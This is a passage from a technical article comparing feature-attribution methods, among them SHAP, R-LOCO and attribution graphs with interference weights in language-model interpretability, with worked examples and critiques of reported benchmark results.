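| x6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |

The SHAP values add up to the prediction of 0.6, as they should, but x3 ranks above x1. An inactive feature outranks a given active one in one of every six instances.

The general theorem covers models that are linear within box-shaped regions and have independent features. Under the theorem, a feature's SHAP value is a sum over all regions, including those that do not contain the instance. If the feature does not help define the region boundaries, each region adds the feature's coefficient there, times the distance of the feature's value from its mean, times a weight. The weight depends on how likely the instance would be to fall in that region if some of its features were unknown.

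This result is narrower than it may sound. The paper's abstract gives features with zero coefficients in a linear model as an example of what a sound method should ignore. But by the theorem's formula, a feature with a zero coefficient in every region that defines no boundary already gets a SHAP value of zero. The features that wrongly receive credit, according to the paper, are ones the model uses for other instances. A defender of SHAP could reply that the scores compare the instance with the whole population, for whom x3 often matters. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the user wants that comparison. The regions of a ReLU network are also not usually boxes, because a unit's switching point can depend on many features.

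Amoukou and Brunel propose an alternative called R-LOCO, which applies drop-and-refit importance within groups of similar instances:

1. Train a model on all the features and one more model without each feature.
2. For each instance, record how much the error rises when each feature is missing.
3. Group instances with similar patterns of importance.
4. Average the importance of each feature within a group, and use these averages to explain every member.
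5. Assign any new instance to the group whose members are closest to it in the original feature values.

The tests of the method used three simulated models and left out the features that define the regions. The figures show the share of truly active features among the highest-ranked ones, averaged over 50 runs.

| Method | Linear within regions | Curved within regions | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
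| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Drop-and-refit, whole population | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

R-LOCO did best on all three, and the results with the true groups suggest that most of its remaining errors come from the grouping step. It also gave much less credit to inactive features. In the first model, it gave them 2 per cent of the total per feature, compared with 12 per cent for SHAP.

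However, the 41 per cent for SHAP is hard to reconcile with the theory. Given SHAP values of 0.75·x1, 0.75·x2, 0.25·x3 and 0.25·x4, the two active features should take about 80 per cent of the top two places. R-LOCO would still lead, but by much less. The comparison also leaves out the plain gradient, which would identify the active features perfectly in the first model because the inactive ones have a slope of zero. The gradient would lose this advantage for someone who can query the model only for predictions, whereas R-LOCO needs just a fixed set of inputs and outputs.

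Amoukou and Brunel replaced highly ranked features with zeros on two real datasets, about diabetes and Californian house prices, and measured the loss of accuracy. On the diabetes data, zeroing the features that R-LOCO ranked highest reduced accuracy the most. On the Californian data, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, after which a rival regional method was slightly better.

The grouping step can miss differences in direction. If the output is x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when x1 is negative, each feature has the same importance in both regions, so R-LOCO cannot distinguish the regions. This does no harm to a ranking by size, but it matters to anyone who needs to know whether x2 raises or lowers the output. Adding the signed change in the prediction to step 2 solves the problem.

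Another regional method accounts for the possibility that several models may fit the data about equally well. In *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*, Tohidian, Hill and colleagues (2026) look for a neighbourhood around an instance where the behaviour of the model or the data is stable. They then estimate how much a feature matters across all the near-optimal models there, not just one. This is useful when features nearly duplicate each other, since a single fitted model may divide the coefficients between them arbitrarily.

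### Weights and attributions inside language models

Researchers who study language models face the same choice between coefficients and contributions, but for features the model has learned rather than input columns. For example, a feature might respond to names of cities. Its activation on a given word is zero when the feature is absent and positive when it is present.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), a team at the AI company Anthropic, developed a way to trace how these features influence one another on a single prompt. They replace parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute and hold its attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, fixed at their values for that prompt. The effect of one feature on the input to another is then linear:

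attribution = activation of the source feature × weight between the two features

An attribution graph scores each connection by multiplying the source feature's activation by the connection's weight, which is βx with a baseline of zero. A source feature with a huge weight therefore gets no attribution on a prompt where it is inactive. The graph explains one prompt and does not rank the connections in the model as a whole.

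A global alternative is to use the weights themselves, which are the same on every prompt for direct connections that do not pass through attention. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many large weights, known as interference weights, connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect on what the model does in practice.

Interference arises because a model has far more features than dimensions to represent them in. For example, three features in a two-dimensional plane can at best point 120 degrees apart. A unit that reads the first feature's direction then also picks up −0.5 times each of the other two, even if the model has no use for those connections. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such interference weights a central issue in moving from explanations of single examples to a global account, and say that avoiding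 them was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

To obtain global weights, Ameisen and colleagues average the attributions over many texts. One version counts an attribution only where the target feature is active. Another gives more weight to places where the target is strongly active:

global weight = weight × (average of source activation × target activation) / (average target activation)

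Suppose one source has a weight of 10 but is never active when the target is, while a second has a weight of 3 and an average activation of 4 when the target is active. Their global weights are 0 and 12, which reverses their ranking by weight alone. Like contribution spread, global weight combines a fixed coefficient with information about the population.

Unlike contribution spread, it reflects the typical contribution, as level importance does, rather than how much the contribution varies, so it would put x2 first in the example model. Similarly, a source feature that is always active at the same level could get a large global weight without explaining why the target responds more strongly in one place than another. Zero is a meaningful baseline here, though, because it means the feature is absent.

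Averages of this kind can also miss inhibition. If a source feature reliably switches the target off, the two are never active together, so the connection's global weight is zero however important it is.

Better features alone would not remove the interference. According to a 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, even perfect features would have to interact through the same limited number of dimensions. The weights between them would still overlap, and some would be irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour.

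Averages of SHAP values need similar care. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses SHAP to explain a logistic regression and a small neural network that take as input 32,768 features learned from a language model. For the logistic regression, it computes SHAP values for the log-odds, which are linear in the features, against a background of 100 training examples. It then averages each feature's signed values over 2,000 other examples and uses the averages to compare the direction of effects.

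For a linear model, that average equals the coefficient times the difference between two sample means. If both samples come from the same population, the means differ only by chance. With these sample sizes, the average for x1 in the example model would typically be about 1 in absolute value and would be negative as often as positive, even though x1's coefficient is 10.

The study also reports the share of a feature's SHAP values that have the same sign, but this check can be misleading for features that are rarely active. The earlier yes/no feature with a coefficient of 50 has a SHAP value of −0.5 in the 99 per cent of instances where it is "no", so 99 per cent of its SHAP values are negative even though its coefficient is positive.
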